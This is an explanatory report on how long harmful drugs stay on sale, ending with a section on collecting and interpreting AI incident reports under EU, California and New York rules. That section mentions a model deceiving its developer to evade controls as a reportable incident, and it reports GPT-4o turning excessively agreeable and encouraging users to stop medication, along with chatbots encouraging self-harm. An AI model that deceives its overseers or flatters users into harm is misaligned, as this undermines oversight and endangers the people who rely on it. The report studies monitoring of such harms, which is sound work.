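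The choice of treatments also differed between countries. Bergman, Boman and Wiholm (1978), in *Epidemiology of adverse drug reactions to phenformin and metformin*, examined Swedish reports from 1965 to 1977. Of the 51 cases of lactic acidosis that they judged the two drugs had caused or might have caused, 50 involved phenformin. Swedish doctors could switch patients to metformin, but it did not reach the US market until 1995. US patients had to rely on diet, insulin or other tablets, so they had more to lose from phenformin's withdrawal.

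### How long a contested withdrawal takes

Most companies agree to remove a drug before the FDA formally withdraws it. The FDA can tell a company that a problem is serious enough to justify removing its drug and ask it to waive its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the agency publishes a short summary of both sides' views instead of making a formal finding.

The FDA approved the injection Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate) in 2011 to prevent premature birth, on condition that a second trial confirm the benefit. That trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women. Birth before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on placebo, but the company refused to withdraw the drug.

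| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | PROLONG is published, and FDA advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company contests it |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale |
| April 2023 | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdraw approval |

Makena was withdrawn 30 months after its withdrawal was proposed, and two years passed before the hearing began. The company's argument deserved consideration because an earlier trial had shown a large benefit in women at higher risk, and most of PROLONG's participants lived outside the United States. But Makena remained available during the dispute.

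The FDA withdrew Makena's approval because the drug did not appear to work. The PROLONG trial had not shown it to be dangerous. The case therefore shows how long the withdrawal procedure can take, but not how the FDA would weigh disputed evidence of harm. A dispute over suspected harm could take longer, or the threat of lawsuits might persuade a company to give up sooner.

In 2024, European regulators suspended medicines containing the same substance after an observational study suggested that people exposed to it in the womb might have a higher risk of cancer. The EMA's safety committee considered this risk possible but unconfirmed. Because the drug also did not seem to prevent premature birth, the unconfirmed risk was enough to justify suspension.

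### A simple decision rule

A small calculation shows why the same doubt can justify suspending one drug and not another. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the probability that the drug is harmful, *H* the loss from leaving a harmful drug on sale, and *B* the loss from needlessly restricting a harmless one. Leaving the drug alone has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Restriction is the better choice when

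*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose restricting a harmless drug would cause 100 units of harm to patients who lose its benefits, and leaving a harmful drug on sale would cause 900. Regulators should then restrict a drug once the probability that it is harmful exceeds 10%. They would expect to restrict some harmless drugs under this rule, because avoiding all such mistakes would leave too many harmful ones on sale.

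| Situation | *B* | *H* | Restrict above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Patients have a good alternative | 20 | 900 | 2% |
| No other treatment for a serious disease | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Trial result due in a year, switching treatment is costly | 46 | 90 | 34% |
| Trial result due in a year, switching treatment costs nothing | 6 | 90 | 6% |

The last two rows assume that the original losses build up over ten years. A harmful drug causes a loss of 90 a year. A needless restriction causes a loss of 40 at the start, when patients have to change treatment, and 6 a year after that. If a trial will settle the question in a year, regulators need to compare only one year of each. The initial 40 then makes up most of the loss from restriction, so the case for waiting is stronger. If switching treatments caused no loss, the threshold would be 6% with or without the trial.

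A promised trial is a reason to delay restricting a drug only if the restriction would do harm that regulators can't undo. One such harm may be the loss of the trial, as with the TIDE trial of rosiglitazone.

The rule treats a drug as either harmful or harmless, but people often disagree about how large a risk is and which patients face it. To use it, someone also has to weigh a heart attack against months of uncontrolled pain. Its main use is to make people state their assumptions. The FDA's two offices could have compared their values for *p*, *B* and *H* to find out why they disagreed about rosiglitazone.

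### Why "not statistically significant" does not mean "no harm"

The probability of harm in this rule is not a p-value. In the earlier invented trial, with 24 heart attacks among 3,000 people on a drug and 16 among 3,000 on placebo, the p-value is about 0.21, so the difference is not statistically significant. But if the drug really raises the risk by half, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four.

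Suppose that before the trial there was a 5% chance that the drug raised the risk by half and a 95% chance that it had no effect. The observed result is about 2.2 times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it has no effect. The odds of harm therefore rise from 5:95 to about 11:95, a probability of a little over 10%. This is about double the probability before the trial and above the threshold in the starting example, even though the trial was "negative".

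Hill complained that researchers too often conclude "no difference" from "no significant difference". Significance tests show what chance could produce, but they can't detect bias, and he thought them unnecessary for very large effects. He had once reported, in 36 tables without any significance tests, that some cotton workers had over three times as much respiratory illness as their colleagues.

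The US Supreme Court dealt with the same mistake in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose, and had received reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Investors sued because the company had not disclosed the reports. Matrixx argued that the reports could not matter to investors unless they were numerous enough to be statistically significant.

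The court unanimously rejected that argument. It noted that doctors and the FDA act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors might care about it too. But it did not decide that Zicam caused loss of smell, or that companies must disclose every report of an adverse reaction. Whether they must disclose one depends on the context, including how serious the reaction is and how plausible its link to the drug is.

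### The cost of false alarms

Hill thought that "relatively slight evidence" might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because the restriction would do little harm if the suspicion was wrong. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, later became a test case for that view. It went on sale in the United States in 1956, and more than 30 million women are thought to have taken it. Its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, was the successor to the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States.

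About 3% of babies have a serious birth defect. Even if Bendectin caused no birth defects, about 900,000 babies from 30 million exposed pregnancies would have one, and many of their mothers would reasonably suspect the drug. Hundreds of families sued. In 1983 Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin because of the cost of the lawsuits, although the FDA had not found that it caused birth defects.

A 1994 meta-analysis by Paul McKeigue and colleagues put the relative risk of birth defects with Bendectin at 0.95 (0.88–1.04). This result is compatible with a rise in some very rare defect, but not with a large rise in defects overall. Courts also came to doubt claims that the drug caused birth defects. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected one because the plaintiffs' experts did not say that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, which would make it the more likely cause of a given child's defect.

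Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose after Bendectin left the market, though other changes in care may have contributed. US women had no approved version for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Hill had underestimated the harm a needless restriction could do.

A true warning can also do damage. In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines told doctors that contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene carried about twice the risk of a blood clot in a vein that older pills did. The estimated rates were roughly 30 cases per 100,000 women a year on the newer pills and 15 on the older ones, a difference of 150 clots a year for every million users. If 1–2% of those extra clots were fatal, two or three women would die.

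The committee advised women not to stop taking the pill suddenly, but many did. The number of abortions among residents of England and Wales rose from about 154,000 in 1995 to 168,000 in 1996, after several years of little change or decline. Analysts have attributed most of the 13,600 extra abortions to the warning, along with thousands of unplanned births. This is probably broadly right, because the rise began soon after the warning, but the number kept rising for several years, which suggests another cause as well. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill, so some women who stopped to avoid a clot ended up at greater risk.

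Later studies mostly confirmed that the newer pills carried a higher risk. If the committee made a mistake, it was in how it presented that risk. "Twice the risk" sounds alarming. If the committee had reported 15 extra cases per 100,000 women and compared that with the risk in pregnancy, more women might have changed brands instead of giving up the pill.

### Precaution or stronger proof

People who favour early action argue that waiting is also a decision, because patients keep taking the drug while experts debate and may suffer irreversible harm to their hearts or pregnancies. The company earns money during the delay and holds much of the evidence, so a high standard of proof gives it a financial reason to leave questions open.

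Those who want stronger proof reply that early estimates of harm are often too high, as the first estimate of rosiglitazone's heart attack risk probably was. They also doubt that restrictions are as easy to reverse as the law suggests, since doctors who have stopped prescribing a drug may not return to it. Doctors who receive frequent warnings may also start to ignore the important ones.

The two sides often have different drugs in mind. The case for precaution depends largely on whether patients have something else to take, as they did with levamisole. Neither side's argument justifies withholding information from doctors, so the low legal standard for a US warning seems right. The British pill warning suggests that a regulator acting on early evidence should at least state how many people the drug is likely to harm and what may happen to those who stop taking it.

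## How long drugs stay on sale after the first report

Half of the drugs withdrawn for causing harm stayed on sale for six years or more after the first published report of that harm. This figure comes from *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a 2016 review by Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson of the University of Oxford. For drugs launched after 1960 the median delay is three years, and in a related study by the same team the median is one year. The median depends heavily on which drugs researchers include and which two events they measure between.

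### The review of 462 withdrawn drugs

The Oxford team looked for prescription medicines that had left the market in any country between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected adverse reactions. They searched the WHO's list of banned and restricted products, regulators' websites, reference books on side effects and medical journals. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, and 75 drugs that companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons.

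For each drug, they then searched for the earliest publication that described the reaction behind the withdrawal. If that publication cited an older report, they used the older report's date. If a drug was withdrawn because of two reactions, they used the date of whichever was reported first. They measured the delay from that date to the drug's first withdrawal in any country.

| Interval | All drugs, median years (middle half) | Launched after 1960 |
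|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The first two medians don't add up to the third because a different drug falls in the middle of each list.

First reports came sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently. Drugs whose harms were reported soon after launch were not withdrawn any faster after the report. The Oxford team concluded that drugs now leave the market sooner after launch mainly because doctors report harms sooner. They suggested that withdrawals are still delayed because causation is hard to judge and regulators respond inconsistently.

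The kind of evidence has also changed. Case reports were the best evidence available for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but for only 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008. Trials and large observational studies are more convincing but take years, so waiting for them may have offset some of the time regulators saved elsewhere.

### Why related studies give different answers

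*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same team, covers 95 drugs for which deaths had been given as a reason for withdrawal, and measures the delay from the first reported death. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of that report, 12 in the second year and 38 (47%) after more than two years.

Deaths did not always lead to quick action, partly because some were from overdoses. The 12 drugs in the sample that were withdrawn over fatal overdoses took an average of 13 years to leave the market after the first reported death, compared with four years for drugs that killed patients at normal doses. A regulator may reasonably respond to overdoses with smaller packs or warnings, since the drug may be safe for people who take it as directed.

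The one-year median comes from *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers 40 drugs withdrawn from every country where they had been sold. The middle half of the delays ran from 0 to 5.8 years. The delays were shorter because these were unusual drugs, even though withdrawing a drug everywhere takes at least as long as withdrawing it from one country. Manufacturers started the withdrawal in 27 of the 40 cases, and 27 of the drugs had deaths attributed to them. A company is more likely to withdraw a product everywhere when the danger is clear or sales are too small to justify defending it.

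### What the medians leave out

All three studies include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. If a dangerous drug is still on sale after 30 years, its delay is missing from the results, which makes the typical delay look too short. This affects recent drugs most. Suppose that harmful drugs always receive their first report two years after launch, and that a quarter of them leave the market after each of four further delays: 1, 4, 10 and 20 years. Researchers who stop counting at the end of 2014 would find the following:

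| Year of launch | Delays they could observe | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1, 4, 10 and 20 years | 7 years |
| 2000 | 1, 4 and 10 years | 4 years |
| 2008 | 1 and 4 years | 2.5 years |

Regulators in this example have not become faster, so the fall from six years to three in the real data may be partly an illusion. The Oxford team report that over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half overall. If they grouped these drugs by launch year, as they did in their charts, the same bias would explain part of that improvement.

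Ending observation in 2014 could hide a benefit of early reporting. If a drug launched in 2000 received its first report in 2001, the researchers could observe a delay of up to 13 years, but only up to four if the report came in 2010. Early reports therefore tend to go with longer recorded delays, even if regulators act on them just as fast or somewhat faster.

Hindsight also distorts the starting date, because the oldest relevant report may not have given anyone a good reason to act. The longest delay in the study of deaths is 56 years, for phenobarbital. A doctor described a fatal poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. But phenobarbital is effective against epilepsy and many countries still use it, so the 1929 report did not show that it should have been withdrawn.

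The delay is sometimes measured from the first report of a harm that wasn't the main reason for the withdrawal. The longest delay among the worldwide withdrawals is 43 years, for aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. That delay starts with the first report of severe allergic reactions, but the manufacturer stopped selling aprotinin in 2007 and 2008 mainly because a trial had recorded more deaths with it than with the alternatives. European regulators later supported its return for some heart operations.

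Most case reports are never properly tested. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a survey of 63 suspected reactions reported in medical journals in 1997. Researchers had not evaluated 52 of them further, and controlled studies supported only three. Some of the others were probably real, but a regulator who suspended every drug at the first report would remove many that were harmless or worth their risks. The Oxford studies can't show how many, because they leave out drugs that stayed on sale.

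Publication dates can also make a delay look too short, since a company or regulator may know of a case long before it appears in a journal. Of the eight known deaths caused by dithiazanine iodide, a worm treatment, two were reported in journals and the other six in a company brochure.

The researchers recorded dates in whole years. A report in December 2003 followed by a withdrawal in January 2004 counts as a delay of one year, while a report in January 2003 followed by a withdrawal that December counts as zero. This hardly affects a median of six years, but a recorded delay of one year could mean anything from a few days to almost two years, so the result for worldwide withdrawals is very approximate.

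### Following every approved drug

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with all newly approved drugs and tracking which ones develop safety problems. In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) did this for 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 45 had gained at least one new boxed warning and 16 had left the market for safety reasons. In total, 56 drugs (10.2%) had one or both of these outcomes.

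Lasser and colleagues nevertheless estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of one of these outcomes over 25 years. The raw percentage is lower because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. Kaplan–Meier analysis allows for this by calculating the risk in each period only among drugs that researchers could still follow. For example, suppose 5 of 100 drugs have one of these outcomes in their first decade. Of the other 95, only 40 have been on sale long enough to follow for a second decade, and 4 of those have one of the outcomes. The raw total is 9%, but the chance of avoiding these outcomes for 20 years is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the estimated risk is 14.5%.

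Half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch, while half of all the changes came within seven. Obvious dangers probably account for many of the early withdrawals, though 16 drugs are too few to show a reliable pattern.

Later studies used different periods and different definitions of a serious safety action:

| Drugs | Share with a later safety action | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 748 approved 1975–2009 | 15.2% gained a boxed warning; 4.3% left the market | Half of the boxed warnings came after 12 years or more |
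| 222 approved 2001–2010 | 32.0%, including safety communications | Median of 4.2 years to the first action |
| 560 approved 2001–2019 | 23.2%, including safety communications | Median follow-up of 12.1 years |
| 52 cancer drugs approved early, 2011–2020 | 69.2%, including ordinary warnings | Median of 2.2 years to the first action |

The figures for 748 drugs come from The Hospitalist's report on a longer study by Lasser and others. That study's abstract, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), gives 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up FDA reviews, compared with 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before it. Faster reviews may have missed more harms, but the FDA may also have become more willing to add boxed warnings.

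*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 drugs and counts 123 safety actions: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors or the public to a risk. A study limited to withdrawals would have missed nearly all of these problems. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* makes a similar case for measuring boxed warnings, because withdrawals are rare and may depend on more than a drug's safety.

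*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) used the 560 drugs to test whether the FDA acted sooner after gaining its new powers in 2007. The FDA took action within five years on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the powers took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards. Among the drugs with such an action, the median time from approval fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. When the researchers included later actions and adjusted for differences between the drugs, they estimated that the time to the first action was 60% shorter for drugs approved afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 85% shorter to 7% longer.

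These results are consistent with either a large improvement or no improvement. They also measure time from approval, so they can't distinguish faster detection from faster decisions.

Follow-up studies may lead to earlier safety actions. Among drugs approved since October 2013, Doernberg and colleagues found that the first safety action came sooner when the FDA had required a study at approval. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required confirmatory studies included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. More thorough checks could explain these differences, but the FDA may also have asked for them when it already had more reason to worry about a drug.

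### Differences between countries

Of the 462 drugs in the Oxford review, 179 were withdrawn in only one country, 240 in two or more, and 43 worldwide. A drug's first withdrawal may therefore make no difference to patients in other countries. In the study of deaths, at least 16 drugs stayed on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

The painkiller metamizole, also called dipyrone, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. According to Onakpoya and colleagues, the first recorded death was in 1952, but Norway and Sweden did not withdraw the drug until 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale but changed its label. Researchers have disputed whether the reaction is more common in some countries than in others. Price and the available alternatives can also affect whether a country withdraws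 the drug.

Regulators who agree about a drug's harm can still respond differently. The diabetes drug troglitazone left the British market in 1997 because of fatal liver damage, but the FDA at first relied on more frequent liver tests, and US sales continued until 2000. In 2002 the consumer advocate Sidney Wolfe listed three other drugs that were still on sale in the United States after safety withdrawals abroad. One was tolcapone, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that had caused fatal liver damage. European regulators let it return in 2004 with strict monitoring, so the American decision to keep it on sale was not obviously wrong.

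The Oxford review found 63 of its withdrawn drugs on the African lists, compared with 309 in Europe. African regulators often have fewer staff and weaker monitoring, so some dangerous drugs probably stay on sale longer there. But the researchers didn't know where each drug had been sold, and some may never have been sold in Africa. They may also have missed some withdrawals, because more than half of African countries had no regulatory website in 2009.

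### Benfluorex

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976, mainly for overweight people with diabetes. Many doctors also prescribed it for weight loss. The body converts benfluorex, like the slimming drugs fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, into norfenfluramine, which can thicken heart valves so that they leak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1997 | Fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine leave the market because of heart-valve damage |
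| February 1999 | A Marseille cardiologist reports valve damage in a benfluorex patient |
| 2003 | Spanish doctors publish a similar case |
| 2007 | The French regulator ends one approved use, for high blood fats, but keeps the drug for diabetes |
| November 2009 | France suspends sales |

More than 12 years passed between the withdrawal of the related drugs and the end of French sales. The likely main cause of delay changed over that time:

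| Interval | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Detection | Nobody had reported a French case, although the related drugs gave doctors a reason to look |
| 1999–2003 | Assessment | The Marseille report did not lead to a systematic check of patients' hearts |
| 2003–2007 | Dispute | Servier maintained that benfluorex was different from the slimming drugs |
| 2007–2009 | Decision | The regulator left the drug on sale for diabetes while evidence accumulated |

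These divisions are approximate, because Servier's position also hindered detection and assessment. Doctors who did not know that benfluorex resembled fenfluramine had little reason to connect it with a leaking heart valve.

A small patient study and an analysis of insurance records finally persuaded regulators, without a huge trial. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and her colleagues compared 27 patients whose leaking heart valves had no known cause with 54 whose leaks had a known cause. Nineteen patients in the first group had taken benfluorex, compared with three in the second. Somebody could have done a study like this years earlier. Researchers then used insurance records for about a million people with diabetes and found that benfluorex users were admitted to hospital for leaking valves about three times as often as non-users.

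The French government's social affairs inspectorate concluded in 2011 that benfluorex should have left the market by 1999. Only one French case of valve damage had been reported by then, but regulators already knew the harm norfenfluramine could cause, and patients had other diabetes drugs with better evidence of benefit. Under the decision rule in the previous section, even a modest probability of harm would have justified suspension.

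In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter, finding that it had known of the risks for years and concealed them. The court also fined the French drug regulator for failing to act sooner. In December 2023 an appeal court added a conviction for fraud and ordered Servier to repay more than €400 million to health insurers. Estimates of deaths in France range from about 500 to 2,100.

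Benfluorex also shows how much the measured delay depends on which report and which withdrawal researchers count. Sales in Spain and Italy had ended by 2005, officially for commercial reasons. If researchers counted those as withdrawals, the delay after the 2003 publication would be two years at most. In France, the delay was six years from that publication and almost eleven from the Marseille report.

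## Collecting and interpreting incident reports about AI models

The Oxford team could measure how long harmful drugs stayed on sale because doctors had published dated reports of individual cases. Nobody can yet do the same for most AI models. Laws in the EU and California require some companies to report serious incidents, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. Most public records of harm from AI come from news stories.

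A rise in AI incident reports is hard to interpret because it can mean that people report more of the harm, that more people use AI, or that each use has become more dangerous (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The same explanations apply to a rise in reports about a drug.

### What companies must report

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) report incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

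| Rule | In force | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Provider | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | Companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider or deployer | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
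| SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developer | 72 hours, according to the governor's office in December 2025 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the events that trigger a report. In the EU, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

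- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which must be reported even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition.

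Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, and he does. The provider might have to report the death in the EU, because the system may have led to it indirectly. California probably wouldn't require a report, since nobody stole the model or lost control of it and a single death doesn't count as a catastrophe under its law.

Outsiders may never see either kind of report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, and the two state laws don't require public disclosure. California's emergency office is due to produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but researchers won't be able to search individual cases as they can with the FDA's drug reports.

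### How the EU changed its dates

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems through a law called the AI Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes these as systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration. AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

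The amended *Article 113* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements, but it does not mention Article 73, which contains the incident-reporting duty. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect.

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

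### Proposals that borrow from drug safety

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems in fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. They propose that AI developers should have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, while users could report lesser harms voluntarily. A long list could overwhelm the system with trivial reports. Existing agencies would analyse the reports in their own fields, so a report about a failed AI medical device would go to the FDA.

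The FDA's staff know more about medical devices than a new AI agency would. But one general-purpose model may fail in a hospital, a bank and a car, and each regulator might see only a case or two. Gailmard and colleagues therefore want agencies to cross-reference their reports, perhaps through a central AI office.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reports, which the government would collect and share with the relevant agencies. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also contributed to the California report, so the two proposals aren't independent. It also warns that in other fields, companies and doctors often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that reviewing compulsory reports of US cyber incidents may cost billions of dollars over ten years.

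*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from anyone affected by a particular AI system and looking for patterns across them. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the scheme. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix the problem, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body is more independent but may know little beyond what people report.

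In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained on social media that it had become excessively agreeable and had encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues treat this as an informal version of their scheme. The complaints worked partly because the problem affected many people and produced funny or shocking examples that others wanted to share. A fault that harmed only a small group might have gone unnoticed.

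Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, focus on healthcare. They propose that patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers report what happened, which version of the AI system was running, how it processed the data, and which other equipment or software affected its output. Reports without sensitive data could go on public software platforms such as GitHub, and designated organisations would analyse the rest in private databases. Developers would also periodically update the safety information for their systems, as drug companies do for their drugs.

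### Which version caused the problem?

A drug's active substance stays the same from one packet to the next, and the batch number helps investigators find a manufacturing fault. But the provider of an AI model that runs on its servers can change the model overnight without changing the model's name.

Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful answers and the provider reverses it after seven days. An analyst who counts incidents by month would see a rise of only 23%, because the other 23 days were normal. If each report included the exact model version, the doubling would be much easier to see.

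Other companies may also modify a model or give it new instructions before putting it in their own apps, and a user may know only the app's name. Doctors in Sweden had the same problem with thalidomide, which they knew as Neurosedyn. If three apps built on one model each receive two reports of the same failure, an analyst needs to know that the apps share a model to recognize the six reports as a cluster.

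The European Commission's reporting template asks for a product's EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version, according to Sidhu and colleagues. These details would help investigators trace a hospital scanner. For a chatbot, they would also need the app's instructions and any tools the model could use. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, may not know that a modified copy exists.

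### What counts as one incident?

A drug report normally concerns one patient, but an entry in an AI incident database may describe one death, a company's estimate about a million users, or a researcher's test that hurt nobody.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries described two conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries about large numbers of conversations or chatbot characters accounted for nearly all of the increase.

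Duplicates also distort the count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs software that collects news reports of AI incidents. The same team found eight matching entries in this collection for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Anyone relying on the original entries would have concluded that incidents had increased almost tenfold.

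News stories may leave out the ages and dates that help software find duplicate drug reports, and a death, a lawsuit and a settlement can each produce a new round of coverage.

Analysts also lack a common vocabulary like MedDRA. Sidhu and colleagues note that some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, that one database may use several schemes, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. It is also unclear whether a fault that returns after a repair counts as a new incident. Regulators could settle this by counting faults and affected people separately, so that a fault that harms 500 people would count as one fault and 500 cases.

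### Separating exposure from harm

To calculate a drug's risk, researchers need to know how many people took it. For AI, they must also decide what counts as exposure. A person might use a chatbot once a month or for six hours a day, and an automated system might make thousands of decisions about people who don't know it exists.

Providers of hosted models can count users and conversations but rarely publish these counts in enough detail. For open-weight models, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the sites offering them publish the number of downloads or queries. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a million people and another might never run.

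Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately and classify the trend:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

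The label is "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak to show a trend. The labels don't measure scale, so a harm can be "mitigating" while the total number of cases grows.

They applied this method to US users who sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They started with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They combined it with figures on chatbot use and OpenAI's tests of how its models respond.

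| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, but conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell. The team labelled the trend "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

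The fall is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers estimated harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rates in OpenAI's tests, so when they divided by the number of conversations, they largely got those failure rates back. The true rates were probably lower, because the tests used particularly difficult conversations. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT. The calculation is good evidence that use grew quickly, but its evidence that responses improved is only as reliable as OpenAI's tests.

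### Why the crisis estimate can't establish cause

ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. This number justifies careful work on how the chatbot responds to them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

To estimate an effect, researchers need to know how many of these people would have been suicidal anyway. The following comparison rates are invented:

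| Weekly rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT | Relative risk for users | Difference among 850 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 1.5 | 425,000 more |
| 0.15% | 1.0 | None |
| 0.20% | 0.75 | 425,000 fewer |

The same figure of 1.3 million people is compatible with harm, no effect or a benefit. Even a real comparison rate might not show which is true, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already lonely or depressed. Users could then have a higher rate even if the chatbot had no effect. Studies of people who take sleeping pills have the same kind of confounding.

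Non-users also have no ChatGPT conversations to examine, so researchers would have to measure suicidal thoughts in both groups another way, such as with a survey.

The count could even rise because a chatbot had improved, since more people might confide in it if they found it more helpful. Errors matter too, because the condition is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%.

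A chatbot provider could get better evidence by randomly assigning users to two acceptable versions of a model and asking about their wellbeing later. Drug companies must recruit patients for such a trial, but a chatbot provider already has millions of users. It would still need their consent, and it couldn't ethically give some users a version it believed to be dangerous.

### Model, application or user

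Investigators can sometimes test the cause of a single AI failure more thoroughly than a doctor can test the cause of a drug reaction. A doctor may be unable to give the drug again because it could kill the patient, but a developer can run the same version of a model on the same input repeatedly.

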